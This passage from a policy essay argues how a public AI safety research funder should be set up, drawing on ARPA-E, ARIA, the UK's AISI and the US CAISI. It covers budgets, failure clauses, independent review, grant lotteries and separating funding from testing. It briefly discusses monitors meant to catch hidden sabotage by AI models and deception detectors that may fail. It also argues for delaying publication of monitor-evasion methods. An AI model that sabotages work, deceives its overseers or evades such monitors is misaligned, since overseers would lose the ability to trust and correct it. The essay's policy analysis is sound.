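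An AI safety funder would also find it harder than an energy funder to stay independent of industry. Program directors in energy often come from industry, but an outsider can test a battery without its maker's help. The best AI models belong to a few companies, which decide how much outsiders may examine. AISI lists "priority access to top models" among its advantages, and its staff includes senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The funder would be short of expertise if it excluded everyone with such ties, but involving them invites the suspicion that the companies are evaluating themselves.

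Experts also disagree about what is worth funding. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals to estimate how often a human would agree with the experts' preferred choice. The estimate was 77%, only about halfway between chance (50%) and full agreement. A failed grant will therefore often have had a respectable critic from the start, whom a hostile committee could invite to testify.

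Safety research has one clear advantage over energy research, which is faster feedback. A new energy technology can take decades to reach the market, while researchers can sometimes test a safety method on a new AI model within weeks. ARIA cited faster feedback as one reason for turning to cybersecurity. A funder that learns quickly can stop a bad project before spending much on it.

### Sponsors who control the money

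Supporters in both parties on the Senate committee that wrote ARPA-E's budget did more than anything else to save the agency in 2017. The same kind of support should work for an American AI safety funder, though CAISI has only part of it.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a bill to put the center into law and authorize its funding. The House science committee approved it in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan proposal that would write existing AI programs into law. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has published a bill on the House website that begins with the center and would also expand AI education at NSF.

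These are all authorizations, which don't provide money. In the spring, a group of House members had to write to the leaders of the appropriations committee asking them to make NIST's AI work a priority. The committee's draft for 2027 gave NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than Trump had requested and 14% less than in 2026. If the center gets its increase, other laboratory work will probably have to shrink further.

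*Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that Democrats take over the majority in January 2027, so CAISSI's supporters may soon have to start again with different people in charge. That is a good reason to recruit appropriators from both parties now. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money. Such support could help, as the Chamber of Commerce's support helped ARPA-E, but it would help less because OpenAI makes some of the systems the center tests.

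A British funder depends more on ministers than on individual legislators. AISI has lasted under three prime ministers from two parties, which is encouraging. It has also changed its name and department, and neither change required Parliament to pass a law.

### Money that lasts longer than the research plan

Project money that never expires helped ARPA-E when DOE withheld funds in 2017, but it did not stop Congress from cutting the agency's funding in 2026.

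A safety funder would benefit from the same rule, but its research plans may need to be much shorter. If progress in AI has a 30% chance each year of making a given approach obsolete, the approach has only a 34% chance of still being useful after three years. ARIA had to change its plan within about two years of publishing it. So the funder should be able to keep its money for several years without having to fund the same idea the whole time.

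ARIA already has some of this freedom. It reviews applications to its current Safeguarded AI call every quarter and tells applicants it may make no awards in a given round. An agency whose money expired in September would find it harder to hold back awards.

### Permission to fail, and a number

ARPA-E has survived without a clause on failure like ARIA's, so a funder can manage without one. Such a clause may still be useful for safety research, because auditors are likely to examine its grants. In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee supports AI research at NSF and NIST but complains that many agencies show "a lack of accountability and oversight of grant funding." Its bill would require inspectors general to review grants at NSF and the Commerce Department, which includes NIST.

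A clause could state that those inspectors should not treat a null result as evidence of waste. It should cover only research grants, because a law that excused a government tester for missing a dangerous model would offend the public and give the tester less reason to be careful.

The same distinction applies to announcing a failure rate. ARPA-E warned in general terms that projects would fail but didn't publish a target, so its history can't show whether a number would have helped. A safety funder could reasonably predict that 70% of its exploratory grants will produce no usable method, but it couldn't expect the same tolerance if it announced that it expects to miss 10% of dangerous AI models. AI safety tests should still have published error rates, as medical tests do, but the purpose should be to warn the people who rely on them.

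AISI has already given such a warning, saying that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If one of those methods fails, AISI can at least show that it did not promise that it would work.

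The funder must also define failure before it sees the results. If a team predicts that its monitor will catch 80% of hidden sabotage in a large model, and the monitor catches 45%, nobody has to argue about whether it worked. Without that prediction, officials could call 45% a promising start. ARIA could say that it had falsified a hypothesis because it had committed to one in advance.

### Reviewers who can say no

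The 2026 review of ARPA-E was useful to the agency's supporters because the reviewers had been free to recommend closure, but it came out too late to affect the House committee's figure. A safety funder's reviewers should have the same independence, and their first review should be due several months before the legislature decides whether to renew the funding.

Choosing reviewers would be harder than in energy, because many of the people who understand the largest AI models work for the companies that make them or own shares in those companies. A panel could hear evidence from these people without letting them vote on its conclusions. It could also include specialists in aviation safety or drug trials, who know how to judge methods for preventing rare accidents.

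A new funder could better measure whether its grants work by awarding some of them by lottery. Reviewers would reject the weak proposals and fund the few that nearly everyone admired, then draw lots among the rest. ARPA-E's evaluators have struggled to tell whether its money helped companies or the agency simply chose good ones. A lottery would largely solve this problem, because winners and losers would differ only by chance. The funder would lose little by using one if experts can't reliably rank the middle group, as *TASTE* suggests. A minister would have to defend making some awards by chance, but that may be easier than defending an official who overruled the experts and was wrong.

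With only 60 grants a year, the comparison would need several rounds to detect anything but a large effect, which is a reason to start the lottery in the first round rather than add it when a review is due.

### Keeping grants apart from safety tests

ARPA-E pays for nuclear research but does not license reactors. It has always been separate from the regulator, so there is no record of how it would have fared otherwise. The older Atomic Energy Commission is a more informative case. It both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics argued that it could not do both honestly. Congress abolished it in 1974 and moved regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

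This is probably the protection a safety funder needs most, because of the damage a missed danger could do. If the same body pays for a test, uses it on a model and tells the public the result, an accident discredits all three activities. To protect the body's reputation as a tester, officials might then stop funding uncertain research. They would also have an incentive to keep using a weak test because they had paid for it.

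AISI already funds outside research and tests the most powerful models before release. It doesn't license them, but that could change. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If Parliament gave AISI the power to block a release, the case for moving the Alignment Project elsewhere would be much stronger.

Separating funding from testing has drawbacks. Testers know which methods fail in practice, and AISI's own alignment team advises the researchers it funds. Two bodies would also compete for a small number of experts. It may be best to give them separate budgets and leaders but let their staff work together. Neither leader should be able to both approve a grant and declare the resulting test good enough for public use.

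Britain could use ARIA as the separate funder, although ARIA also contributes to the Alignment Project. ARIA and AI safety already fall under different ministers. When Onwurah wrote a letter asking about both ARIA and the Hugging Face break-in, McDonald answered only the questions about ARIA and left AI safety to the AI minister. In the US, NSF or DARPA could fund the riskiest research while CAISI focused on testing.

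### Should a safety funder avoid failing in public?

Some people who accept this argument for energy might still object that AI safety is too young a field to fail in public. A bankrupt battery company doesn't persuade anyone that batteries are impossible. But legislators have only a vague idea of what alignment research is, and a few embarrassing projects could convince them that it is worthless. Companies that oppose regulation would have a reason to encourage that conclusion. Careful researchers who had nothing to do with the failed projects would be hurt too. On this view, a public funder should begin with modest work that is likely to succeed, and leave the long shots to philanthropists until the field has earned more trust.

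The objection is a good reason to avoid overpromising and to keep early grants small, but not to hide failures or fund only low-risk projects. If philanthropists and companies paid for all the long shots, the public would have little say in which dangers they studied. The low-risk projects might also succeed without helping much, for example by improving methods that everyone expects to fail on more powerful systems.

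Hiding failures is worse in safety than in energy, because people may rely on a method that doesn't work. Suppose 20 teams try the same useless method for detecting deception, and each has a 5% chance of getting a good result by luck. The chance that at least one does is 64%. If only the successful team publishes, a company may install its detector and trust a dangerous model. Publishing the other 19 null results would have prevented that. GM tested Envia's battery and found it was weaker than advertised, but people might not find out that a deception detector doesn't work until after an accident.

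Withholding results also creates suspicion. CAISSI had already stopped publishing its tests when its staff were asked to report to the White House. Critics of the arrangement worried that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the AI industry, and without published reports outsiders had little way to check. A funder that regularly published bad results could more easily deny such a charge.

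Some details of a failure should stay private for a while. A paper that explains exactly how to evade a monitor could help an attacker, or a future AI system trained on the text. The funder can announce immediately that the monitor failed, tell the companies using it how it failed, and publish the evasion method after they have had time to replace the monitor.
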